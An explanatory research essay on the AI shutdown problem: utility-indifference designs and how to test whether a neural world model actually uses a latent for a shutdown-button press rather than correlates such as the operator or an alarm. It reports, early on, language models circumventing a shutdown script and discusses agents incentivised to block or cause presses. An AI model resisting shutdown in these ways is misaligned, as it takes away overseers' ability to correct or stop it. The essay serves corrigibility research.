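# Does a neural world model use its representation of a shutdown event, or only contain a correlate of it?

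## Why an off-switch design needs the model's own record of the button press

The shutdown problem is to design an artificial agent that stops when someone presses its shutdown button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. It is part of the study of corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction from the people responsible for it. A simple program is easy to halt, but an agent that can plan may find ways to avoid being halted. Some agents rank outcomes with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Under almost any such function, the agent scores higher by staying on, so its best plan can include keeping people away from the button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out a small formal model of this situation, and much of the later work starts from it.

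Researchers disagree about how serious the difficulty is. Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) circumvented the script and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) finds this weak support for the larger fear, because nothing harmful depended on the task and the resistance disappeared when Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three models explicitly how to shut themselves down. The paper also argues that the technical remedies considerably reduce performance. Those tests concern how language models handle conflicting instructions. The remedy described below is for a different kind of agent, one that plans with an explicit utility function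 and a model of the world, and its requirements for that model do not depend on the size of the risk.

### Making the agent indifferent to the button

The remedy is utility indifference. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. A capable AI would take control of the detonator before defecting. Armstrong proposed leaving the AI's goals alone, however obscure, and adjusting only the value it places on outcomes in which a chosen event happens, so that their average value equals that of outcomes in which the event does not happen. The AI then gains nothing by making the event more or less likely.

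A fixed reward for shutting down will not work. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to prevent the button press, and if it is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to cause the press, perhaps by behaving alarmingly enough that somebody shuts it down. Even a well-chosen reward can become too low, for example if the agent wins the lottery and has more to lose from shutdown. The reward therefore has to change with the agent's expectations.

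A later one-line form of Armstrong's construction does this:

$$(1 - I_{\text{Press}}\,I_{u\to v})\,u \;+\; I_{\text{Press}}\,I_{u\to v}\,(v + C)$$

Here $u$ is the utility function the agent starts with and $v$ is the one it should follow after the press; for an off-switch, $v$ rewards shutting down. $I_{\text{Press}}$ is 1 if someone presses the button and 0 otherwise. $I_{u\to v}$ is 1 if the change from $u$ to $v$ happens, which a press nearly always causes. Their product is 1 only when both events happen, and the agent then scores the outcome by $v$ plus a compensation $C$. Otherwise it scores the outcome by $u$ alone.

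The compensation is a difference between two expectations:

$$C = E(u \mid \text{Press}, \neg(u\to v)) - E(v \mid \text{Press}, u\to v)$$

The compensation $C$ is what the agent would expect to get under $u$ if the button were pressed and the change failed, minus what it would expect under $v$ if the button were pressed and the change succeeded. Suppose these amounts are 100 and 20. Without compensation, the agent loses 80 when the change succeeds, so it would give up anything less than 80 to block it. With $C = 80$, the agent gets 20 + 80 = 100 if the change succeeds, the same as if the press had done nothing. If the agent instead expected 150 under $v$, $C$ would be −50, which would remove its reason to hurry the change along.

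The formula works only if the change has a small chance of failing. If that chance were zero, the expectation of $u$ given a press without a change would be undefined, because averaging over outcomes that cannot occur means dividing zero by zero. Armstrong encountered the same problem in 2010 and recommended tying the event to something irreducibly random, such as a quantum measurement.

Soares and colleagues used a close variant that compares pressed with unpressed outcomes. They proved that the agent shuts down when it observes the press and, before that, will accept no loss of utility, however small, to change the chance of a press. They also found that the agent will make no effort to ensure that the machines it builds obey the button, and that it can have an incentive to cause presses at particular times. In their example, an agent that earns 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it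 lands tails builds a small arm that presses the button on tails. The agent calculates expected value only over cases where the button stays unpressed, and with the arm in place those are all heads, so the expected value rises from 5 to 10. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) reviewed the successors to utility indifference and found none that secured every part of corrigibility, even across toy examples.

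### The event that the formula takes for granted

All of this assumes that $I_{\text{Press}}$ has the right value. The formula contains no rule for working it out.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define an event as a map from complete histories to the interval from 0 to 1, where a complete history lists every observation and action from start to finish. The value is the probability that the event happened in that history, and it falls between 0 and 1 when the history leaves room for doubt. This defines the indicator but doesn't specify how an engineer would obtain one. In a toy model, the engineer can write it down, as Soares and colleagues do when they stipulate a set of observations that count as a press. Armstrong acknowledged that outside toy models, people are unlikely to be able to sort possible worlds as the method requires. The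 AI would be better at it, but Armstrong thought that leaving the job to the AI could be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that when the agent's estimate of the world differs from the truth, the engineer must apply the methods within the agent's estimate. Suppose the engineers, working from an accurate picture, value life without the change at 100 and life after it at 20, so they set $C$ to 80. If the agent's own model puts the value of life after the change at 50, the agent compares 50 + 80 = 130 with 100 and favors the change by 30. To make the agent indifferent, the compensation must equal the loss the agent itself expects. The indicator must likewise pick out the press in histories as the agent's model represents them.

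A wire from the button to the agent's input would report only whether the button is down now. $C$ is an average over futures, most of which will never happen, so the indicator has to be read from states that the model computes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) includes a design whose emergency stop relies on a function, stop_pressed(s), which returns true if the button is down in state s. The design can assume this function because the stop acts on the real state and the agent's planning leaves the stop out. For agents that observe the world through limited sensors, the states inside a learned model have their own format. The designer must therefore supply another function that extracts sensor readings from predicted states, and those readings should agree with what the real sensors would show.

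More recent proposals leave the same gap open. Wentworth and Lorell, in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, build an agent out of two subagents, one planning as though the button will stay up and the other as though it will go down. They leave aside, among other problems, how to make the subagents' notion of "button pressed" match the operator's. The *Stop button* proposal compares what happens when a human tries to press the button with what happens when nobody does. It requires a model modular enough to contain an identifiable variable for "human wants to press the button". Not every design needs a model that represents the press, since the method in *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) also suits agents that learn to act without a model of the world.

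It is also easy to mistake another event for the button press. Carey and Everitt's formal treatment distinguishes the human's request, the agent's decision to obey it, and whether the agent and any machines it has built have stopped. The press is different from all three. An operator can want the agent off and not reach the button, and the agent can keep running after the button is pressed. Let $B$ stand for the pressing of the button that switches the agent off, with $B = 1$ if it has happened. "Shutdown event" means only this press and nothing that follows from it.

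Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that events a model cannot tell apart share a single indicator. If an alarm sounded in exactly the histories where someone pressed the button, nothing inside the model would make the indicator represent the press rather than the alarm. In practice, two events usually overlap only partly, and an indicator that follows the wrong one can still be wrong about the press. Suppose the indicator follows the operator's presence, because the operator was nearly always in the room when the button was pressed. It will then register a press whenever the operator stands beside an untouched button, and miss one made by a colleague while the operator is out. As a result, the formula applies $v$ and adds compensation in the wrong histories, and $C$ is an average over the wrong histories too.

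### Reading a latent and changing it

In current systems, the model of the world is usually a neural network. Here, a world model is a network trained to predict what will happen next from past observations and actions. To make a prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A latent is all or part of these activations, such as a single direction. Training rewards only accurate prediction and doesn't label any latent as the button press, so if the network represents $B$ at all, someone has to find out where.

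The usual tool is a linear probe. With the network frozen, the researcher records the latent at many moments when the true value of $B$ is known and fits a weighted sum of the activations to predict $B$. If the sum also predicts $B$ at moments not used for fitting, $B$ is decodable from the latent. The other basic tool is an intervention, in which the researcher overwrites part of the latent while the network is running, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and checks whether and how the prediction changes.

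In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and one of its neurons tracked very accurately whether a review was favourable. When the researchers held that neuron at 0 while the network wrote text, the text was negative, and when they held it at 1, the text was positive. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) treat the experiment as an exemplary case, because reading the neuron alone would not have shown that it had anything to do with the output.

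Li and colleagues also describe how a network can encode a variable without using it. If a latent $Z$ consists of two parts, $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and the network's later layers take input only from $Z_2$, then $Z_1$ can carry a perfect trace of the variable. A probe on $Z$ will score perfectly, even though changing $Z_1$ never alters a prediction. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because, with enough dimensions, some linear map will probably pick out some simple feature of the world whether or not the network uses it. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the related point that a probe can score highly whether the variable dominates the network's representation or accounts for only a small part of its variation.

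A variable is decodable if a probe can read it from a latent. This is different from the latent being causally used as a representation of the variable, which means that changing the latent's value changes the network's predictions in the way a change in the variable should.

An off-switch design needs a latent that both tracks the button press and affects the model's predictions. The subagents that Wentworth and Lorell describe plan under an imposed button state, and *Stop button* likewise holds its variable at a chosen value while the model simulates what follows. If the latent that an engineer sets to "unpressed" sits in $Z_1$, which the predictions don't use, the setting changes neither the simulation nor the agent's plan. Armstrong's formula only has to read the press, but an unused trace may be unreliable even for that. Prediction error during training corrects the parts of a network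 that its predictions depend on. Nothing comparable keeps an unused trace tied to the press when circumstances change, so the trace can drift while the model continues to predict well.

No published study appears to have run these tests on a shutdown event, so the evidence has to come from other variables. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, studied IRIS, a world model that predicts the next frames of Atari games. On Breakout, linear probes accounted for about 85% of the variance in the ball's horizontal position and over 99% of the variance in the paddle's. Zhang then shifted one layer's activations along the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, and a shift along the paddle's direction had about 16 times the effect of an equally strong shift along the ball's.

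Zhang concludes that the network uses these representations. The experiment goes further than a probe can, but it measured how far the predictions moved, not where they moved. An intervention that moved the predicted ball to the left could have scored the same as one that garbled the picture. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026), which covers world models that carry a state forward from step to step, adds that an edit should change the targeted information without broadly corrupting the rest. If an edit changes the latent from "unpressed" to "pressed", the model should then predict that the agent powers down, while the operator's position and the alarm's volume stay the same. A researcher can test for this by copying the latent from a run with a press into a run without one, which is called an interchange intervention.

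## Separating the press from the operator and the alarm before testing

To score such a swap, a researcher has to know beforehand what the network should predict, which depends on what the copied latent stands for. If it stands for the press, the network should now predict that the agent halts, but if it stands for the operator's presence, the prediction might or might not change, depending on where the operator was in each run. The first step is therefore to write each competing hypothesis as a high-level causal model, a small diagram of named variables and rules that describes one way the network might compute its prediction. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) treats the network itself as a low-level causal model whose variables are the individual dimensions of its activations. A hypothesis gains support when an intervention on the network and the matching intervention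 on the high-level model produce the same output.

### Four rules for predicting the halt

Let $O = 1$ if an operator is in the room and $A = 1$ if an alarm is sounding. A network could use any of four rules to predict that the agent halts: $B = 1$, $O = 1$, $A = 1$, or both $O = 1$ and $A = 1$. All four rules do well on ordinary data because the press, the operator and the alarm tend to occur together.

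The running example from here on is an invented set of 1,000 recorded cases. Someone pressed the button in 500 of them, and the agent halted in those cases and kept running in the rest. The last four columns give each rule's prediction, where 1 means "halts".

| Press $B$ | Operator $O$ | Alarm $A$ | Cases | $B$ rule | $O$ rule | $A$ rule | "$O$ and $A$" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 450 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
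| 1 | 1 | 0 | 40 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We can start from the top row and change one variable at a time. Removing the press changes only the $B$ rule's prediction. Sending the operator out changes the predictions of the $O$ rule and the "$O$ and $A$" rule, and silencing the alarm changes those of the $A$ rule and the "$O$ and $A$" rule.

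The effect of a single change depends on the starting point. In a silent, empty room with no press, bringing the operator in switches the output of the $O$ rule to "halts", but no single change from that row switches the output of the "$O$ and $A$" rule. A researcher who tested only from there could conclude that a network following the "$O$ and $A$" rule ignores both the operator and the alarm.

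Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) used this approach on language models in *Mixing Mechanisms*. They asked how a model answers "What does Tim love?" after reading that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The model might look up a position in the list, look up the name, or follow a direct pointer to the answer. They paired this text with another in which Ann came second and loved pie, and the question was about Ann. They copied activations from the second run into the first. If the activations carried a position, the answer should become "jam", the second item in the original list. If they carried the name, it should become "ale", which Ann loves in the original list. If they carried a pointer, it should become "pie". If the copy had no effect, the answer would stay "tea".

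Earlier work on lists of two or three items had supported only the position hypothesis. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 items and found that position explained only about 20% of one model's behaviour in the middle of the list. They found that the name and the pointer explained much of the rest.

In their design, "pie" was also the answer to the second question, so that result could mean that the copy had carried over a finished answer instead of a pointer. They needed a further experiment to decide. The 1,000 cases have the same ambiguity. The agent halted after every press, so a latent that holds the finished prediction "the agent halts" would look the same as a latent for the press. Cases with a disconnected button, where a press has no effect, would distinguish the two.

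### Causes, effects and shared causes

Two events are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In the running example, the operator is present in 56.5% of cases and someone presses the button in 50%. By chance, the two would occur together in about 28% of cases, but they do so in 49%. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when two events are correlated like this, the first causes the second, the second causes the first, or both have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) reviews proposed counterexamples, some from quantum physics and some from events that overlap, but the three categories are still useful for sorting the correlates of a button press.

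The operator's presence is a cause of the press, since somebody usually has to be in the room to make it. The lights going out and an entry appearing in a log are effects of it. The alarm shares a cause with it, if a fault both sets off the alarm and gives people a reason to press. Reichenbach's own illustration of a shared cause is a theatre troupe whose two leads each fall ill on 17% of nights. By chance they would both be ill on about 3% of nights, but they are both ill on about 7%, because they eat at the same restaurants and sometimes share tainted food. (An alarm could also be a cause, if operators press because they hear it, or an effect, if an engineer has wired it to the button.)

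How an engineer can separate a correlate from the press depends on which kind of correlate it is. An operator can stand beside the button without touching it, and a drill can sound the alarm when there is no fault. Effects are harder to separate because they follow the press unless somebody interferes. The engineer has to cut the connection between the button and the lights, or switch the lights off by hand without touching the button. Effects may also be the easiest correlates for a network to pick up, because a room going dark changes far more pixels in a video than a finger pressing a button does.

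### Before and after the press

Responding to the operator's presence can be correct for a network that has to forecast, a minute ahead, whether the agent will halt. In the running example, a press occurs in 490 of the 565 cases with an operator (87%) and in 10 of the 435 cases without one (2%). The network's estimate of the probability of a halt should therefore rise sharply when an operator walks in.

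Once the press has either happened or not, the operator should stop mattering. The agent halted in all 490 cases with a press and an operator, and in all 10 with a press and no operator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) describes the general pattern, which Reichenbach called screening off. If an event affects a later one only through something in between, then once the thing in between is fixed, the earlier event makes no difference to the probability of the later one. Here the operator affects the halt only through the press:

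$$P(\text{halt} \mid B, O) = P(\text{halt} \mid B)$$

The tests check for this independence inside the network, so they must use the latent from a moment after the press is settled and examine a prediction made from then on. If a researcher changes the operator latent earlier and the predicted halt shifts, the shift does not distinguish a network with a sound press variable from one with none.

Screening off also requires that the operator can halt the agent only by pressing the button. If the operator can also pull the plug, the operator's presence still helps predict a halt even after accounting for the press, and an accurate network should keep using that information. The simplest remedy is to run the tests in a setting where only the button stops the agent.

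The network's input has to show whether the button was pressed, even when the press is already in the past. If the camera doesn't show the button, the network has to infer the press from the operator and the alarm. In the running example, the button was pressed in 95% of cases with both present, 44% with only the operator, 29% with only the alarm, and none with neither. The best yes-or-no guess is therefore "pressed" when both are present and "not pressed" otherwise, so the "$O$ and $A$" rule would be a good one for a network whose input doesn't show the button.

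### Two networks and eight combinations

The running example uses two invented networks. N1 computes $B$ from its observations and predicts a halt when $B = 1$. It also encodes $O$ and $A$, which it uses to predict other things, such as where the operator will be in the next frame and whether the noise will continue. N2 encodes $O$ and $A$ for the same purposes but has no press variable. It computes "$O$ and $A$" and predicts a halt when the result is 1.

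N1 makes no errors on the 1,000 cases. N2 makes 75: it misses 50 presses and predicts 25 halts that don't happen. Its accuracy is therefore 92.5%, and no rule that uses only the operator and the alarm does better. An engineer who saw only this accuracy might think N2 was a slightly noisy version of N1. A probe can also predict the press well from either network.

A separated test set fixes this by including all eight combinations of press, operator and alarm equally often. N1 is still right every time, but N2 is right half the time, as is any other rule that doesn't use $B$, because each combination of operator and alarm occurs as often with a press as without one. Engineers can stage the combinations or generate them in a simulator, and they must keep the test cases out of training.

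One of the eight is a remote press, in which someone presses the button over a network link while the room is empty and the alarm is silent. The 1,000 cases contain no remote presses, so two rules fit them perfectly: "halt if someone presses the button" and "halt if someone presses the button and either the operator or the alarm is present". The rules differ only on the remote press. A network following the longer rule would have a real press variable but would still fail to predict the halt after a remote press.

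Recording more cases of the same kind cannot decide between the two rules. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. However much data of that kind a learner receives, its worst-case expected error about interventions is at least half the largest disagreement about interventions between any two models that fit the data. The paper's method repeatedly runs an intervention on which the remaining candidate models disagree, discards those that predicted its result incorrectly, and stops when the rest agree on every permitted intervention.

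Stopping there is safe only if the correct model was on the list at the start. Khanzadeh and colleagues built networks in which every candidate relied on a certain internal unit, but the network's real computation bypassed it. Setting that unit changed nothing, but the method never tested this because the candidates all agreed about what setting it should do. At the widest range of interventions they tried, 97% of the runs that could set the unit ended with a worthless guarantee. Twenty extra randomly chosen interventions exposed 69% of these.

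With three yes-or-no variables, an engineer can test every combination. There are 256 possible rules from $B$, $O$ and $A$ to "halts" or "keeps running", and the results on all eight combinations rule out all but one. Identifying the rule gets harder when the engineer adds the lights, the log entry and whatever else accompanies a press. Five variables make 32 combinations and ten make 1,024, and the list of variables can still omit the one that the network uses. For that reason, a few randomly chosen tests are worth adding.

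A wrong prediction on the remote press is also ambiguous. The network may lack a press variable, or it may have one that fails because the scene is too unfamiliar. Either way, the network is unfit for a design that has to recognise remote presses. The other seven combinations help to distinguish the two explanations. N2 also fails on three of them, all of which occur in the 1,000 cases: a press with only the operator, a press with only the alarm, and both correlates without a press. A network that gets those three right and misses only the remote press is therefore not computing "$O$ and $A$".

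### Whether training produces a separate press variable

If the operator and the alarm were present together at every press in the training data, and at no other time, N1 and N2 would make identical predictions. Training for prediction would then not favor representing the press separately, and a network might learn whichever signal was easier to compute.

Khanzadeh and colleagues produced this outcome with images of three handwritten digits. The network had to use the first digit to select one of the other two, then report whether the selected digit was 5 or more. In training, digits of 5 or more were always reddish and lower digits greenish. Networks trained on 60,000 such images made no errors on new images of the same kind. When they edited a single digit so that its colour could disagree with its value, the networks departed from the intended rule on 26% of edits, because they had learned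 to use colour. When one digit in ten had a random colour during training, that figure fell to 3%.

The running example has exceptions too, since the press and "$O$ and $A$" differ in 75 of the 1,000 cases. If the button is visible in a network's input and the network trains on enough such data, learning $B$ could improve its predictions. The digit result suggests that a small share of exceptions can be enough, though a button press may be much harder to detect than the shape of a digit.

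Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs near-optimally under a large enough set of changes to that environment, including forcing any variable to a chosen value. An agent that performed well while engineers separately forced presses, moved operators and triggered alarms would therefore have to distinguish the three, provided they affect its utility. The proof assumed that the agent's decisions don't affect the environment, which is false of an agent that can guard its own off switch. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extended the result to agents whose decisions do affect it.

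These theorems assume an agent that already performs well under such changes. They don't show that ordinary training will produce one, and Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data fail to identify. The theorems also recover the causal model from the agent's choices, so they don't show whether the network has a single latent for the press, or where it would be.

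Work on joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) comes closer to that question. These networks learn by predicting a representation of an observation instead of its pixels. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that one such method recovers the world's underlying variables up to a rotation. The proof requires those variables to be independent and Gaussian (distributed along a bell curve). The press, the operator and the alarm are strongly correlated and each take only two values, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even where the guarantee holds, the rotation can spread one variable across many coordinates.

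Liu, Huang and Shi (2026), in *I Act Therefore I Am*, proved a stronger result for JEPAs that also receive actions as input. Under their conditions, each learned coordinate corresponds to exactly one underlying variable, apart from relabelling and rescaling. The main conditions are:

- Different states of the world must produce different observations, so the press has to be visible in some way.
- The random disturbances to each variable must be independent. A hidden fault that triggers the alarm and the press at the same instant would break this.
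- The training objective must reward the network for keeping information as well as for predicting.
- For $d$ variables there must be $2d + 1$ actions that change the variables' behaviour in sufficiently different ways. With three variables, that means seven actions.

In simulations, a score for how well single coordinates matched single variables rose from 0.857 with five actions to 0.959 with fifty. On one visual task, a decoder recovered 98.9% of the state's variance from a rival method's network, but the network scored only 0.485 on the match because it mixed the variables together.

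The condition on actions requires every variable's behaviour, including that of the press, to depend on the action. This is awkward for an off switch, because the design is meant to produce an agent that does not interfere with the press. Engineers might satisfy the condition by using their own scripted moves as the actions, such as pressing the button or calling the operator away. This seems permissible because the theory counts any observed outside input as an action, but its mathematics assumes variables that change smoothly, and a press is all or nothing.

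Engineers can also build some separation into the network. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) divided a world model's latent into four groups, according to whether the agent can control the content and whether it matters for reward. This raised the planning score from 0.175 to 0.199 on familiar tasks, where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. The division wouldn't isolate a button press, because the press, the operator and the alarm could all fall into the same group.

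Scripted presses have a further advantage if their timing is random. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, notes that a model trained only to predict observed events can learn their correlations without learning what would happen under different actions. Kori and Russo (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models*, state that a prediction can be read as the effect of an action only if the action is random or the model accounts for everything that influences both the action and its outcome. If people press only when something has gone wrong, a network may attribute the consequences of the fault to the press. Pressing at random times, whatever the state of the operator and the alarm, removes the correlation between faults and presses and adds remote presses to the training data.

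## Fitting a linear probe, and how it picks up a correlate

Once engineers have recorded or staged their cases, they can look for a latent in the network that tracks the press. Most would start with a linear probe, which takes little compute to fit and leaves the network unchanged. But fitting favors any latent that predicts the label, including latents that track the operator or the alarm, since both predict the press very well in the 1,000 cases.

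### From recorded runs to an accuracy

The engineers first choose a time step and a layer. As before, the time step should come just after the press is settled. The layer matters because early layers may hold little more than a re-encoding of the camera image, while the last layers may already hold the finished prediction "the agent halts". A common approach is to fit one probe per layer and compare them.

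They then record the latent $z$ for every case and set some runs aside for testing. The split has to be by run, not by frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and a probe could classify a test frame correctly just because it was trained on the one before it. On the remaining runs, they fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w \cdot z + b$ is positive when $B = 1$ and negative otherwise.

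A layer can have thousands of activations, and when these outnumber the training cases, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even random ones. Only accuracy on the test runs therefore counts. Penalizing large weights also reduces this overfitting. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that least-squares probes without such a penalty put most of their weight on directions along which the activations barely vary, and that swapping the activations along those directions between runs did not change the output as it should. Such directions tend not to reappear when the researcher refits the probe on a separate sample.

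A low score can also mislead, if the label is not the one the network uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes probes on a network trained on records of Othello games. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours" were right 99% of the time.

In the running example, a probe that reads only the operator is right in 915 of the 1,000 cases, or 91.5%. One that reads only the alarm is right in 91.0%, and one that reads "$O$ and $A$" is right in 92.5%. If the engineers hold out 200 cases at random, the "$O$ and $A$" probe will get only about 15 of them wrong. On the separated test set, the accuracy of all three probes falls to 50%.

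### Why the direction tilts even when the network encodes the press

One might hope that this happens only in networks like N2, which have no press variable. It can happen in N1 as well. Suppose N1's latent is

$$z = B\,u_B + O\,u_O + A\,u_A$$

where $u_B$, $u_O$ and $u_A$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. The simplest probe direction is the difference of class means: the average latent over the 500 cases with a press, minus the average over the 500 without. The operator was present in 98% of the cases with a press and 15% of those without, and the alarm was sounding in 92% and 10%. The difference is therefore

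$$d = u_B + 0.83\,u_O + 0.82\,u_A$$

The cosine between $d$ and $u_B$ is $1/\sqrt{1 + 0.83^2 + 0.82^2} = 0.65$, an angle of about 49°. If N1 encodes the operator and the alarm three times as strongly as the press, their coefficients in $d$ triple, and the cosine drops to 0.27, an angle of 74°.

The engineers can get a yes-or-no answer by projecting each latent onto $d$ and setting a threshold halfway between the two class averages. The threshold is 1.39 when N1 encodes all three variables equally strongly and 8.48 when it encodes the correlates three times as strongly.

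| $B$ | $O$ | $A$ | Score, equal strength | Probe's answer | Score, correlates ×3 | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.65 | pressed | 15.85 | pressed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.83 | pressed | 8.47 | not pressed |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.82 | pressed | 8.38 | not pressed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | not pressed | 1.00 | not pressed |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.65 | pressed | 14.85 | pressed |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.83 | not pressed | 7.47 | not pressed |
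| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.82 | not pressed | 7.38 | not pressed |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | not pressed | 0.00 | not pressed |

With equal strengths, the probe is right in 97.5% of the 1,000 cases but only 75% of the separated test set, because it misses the remote press and predicts a press whenever both correlates are present. With stronger correlates, its outputs match the "$O$ and $A$" rule in every row, though only by a narrow margin in one. An engineer who saw the probe score 92.5% and then 50% might conclude that N1 has no press variable, even though N1 has a perfect one.

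A regression probe instead chooses the weights that jointly give the best prediction. On the latent above, least squares puts all its weight on $u_B$, since $B$ alone predicts the press without error. But if we add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along $u_B$ and leave the operator and the alarm exact, the weights become 0.18 on the press, 0.42 on the operator and 0.36 on the alarm. The probe's cosine with $u_B$ falls to 0.31, less than half that of the difference of means, which the noise doesn't shift on average.

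*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the two directions a filter and a pattern. A regression probe finds the filter, which is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read. The difference of means finds the pattern, which is the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes. On Waterbirds, a set of images in which most birds appear against a matching background, results improved steadily as the researchers moved from the filter toward the pattern. But the pattern also includes other features that change with the concept in the data. In the 1,000 cases, the operator and the alarm change with the press, so the activations move along all three directions. If the engineers computed the difference of means from cases balanced like the separated test set, they would get $u_B$ exactly.

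### A probe can lean on a correlate it doesn't need

In the noisy example, the probe gains accuracy by using the correlates. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can use them even when they don't improve its accuracy. They assumed conditions that favor the probe: the concept and the correlate occupy separate coordinates of a frozen latent, and the concept's coordinates alone separate the two classes perfectly. Even then, a max-margin probe, which chooses the boundary farthest from the nearest cases, will give the correlate some weight if the correlate separates the classes among the cases nearest the ideal probe's boundary. Logistic regression without a penalty approaches the same max-margin boundary on separable data if it trains for long enough.

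For example, suppose the latent has a press coordinate and an operator coordinate, both centred on zero. In the hardest cases, where an arm half hides the button, the press coordinate is only +0.2 for a press and −0.2 for no press, while the operator coordinate is +1 for a press and −1 for no press. In the easy cases, the press coordinate is +1 for a press and −1 for no press, and the operator coordinate is the reverse. A probe that uses only the press coordinate makes no errors and has a margin of 0.2. Tilting it 22° toward the operator coordinate raises the margin to 0.56, still with no errors, so the max-margin probe is the tilted one. But the tilted probe misses a half-hidden press by someone working from another room, which the untilted probe catches.

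The theorem depends on the condition about the hardest cases. If every press gave an equally clear reading, all the cases in the running example would be equally near the boundary, including the 85 where press and operator disagree, and the theorem would not apply.

Kumar and colleagues also proposed a spuriousness score, which compares a classifier's accuracy on the cases that break the correlation with that of a clean classifier. Of the 85 such cases here, a probe that reads only the operator gets none right and scores 1, the worst value. The difference-of-means probe on N1 with equal strengths gets 60 right and scores 0.29. In their experiments on synthetic sentences, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length. As they repeatedly fitted a length probe and removed its direction, the probes' spuriousness scores rose close to 1 whatever the strength of the correlation,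 even though the task and the concept could each be predicted perfectly from their own features.

They saw a related effect with sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tended to accompany contradictions. They trained a network to discard information about those words, but could not get a probe's accuracy at detecting them down to 50%. The accuracy levelled off at a value set by the correlation, as one would expect if the probe was detecting contradiction instead. Likewise, a press probe can reach 91.5% accuracy on a network whose only information about the press is the operator's presence.

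### Checks that need no intervention

Researchers have several ways to test a probe without overwriting anything inside the network. Each rules out a different explanation for a high score.

The probe may have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and training a second probe to predict it. Since the labels are arbitrary, the probe can predict them only by memorizing each word's label. On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its slightly higher accuracy on real parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Comparing layers by the gap between the two scores, called selectivity, can also change which layer looks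 best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the random labels in control tasks make them unlike natural language, and that a pure memorizer does best on them. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random labels, which made it look the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite.

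A control task built on words doesn't carry over directly to a world model, where a probe might memorize the room or the time step instead. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to probes that could exploit a state's position in a sequence, by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. Engineers could likewise shuffle the press labels only among cases with the same values of $O$ and $A$. A probe that reads "$O$ and $A$" would score 92.5% on both the real and the shuffled labels, while one that reads the press would score 100% on the real labels and no better than 92.5% on the shuffled ones. An ordinary control task wouldn't reveal this difference, because a probe that reads the operator can also be highly selective.

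Fitting the same probe to an untrained network tests whether the architecture alone can account for the signal. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of the camera image, and a probe may be able to detect a darkened room from it. If the probe scores as well on the untrained network as on the trained one, training did not produce the signal.

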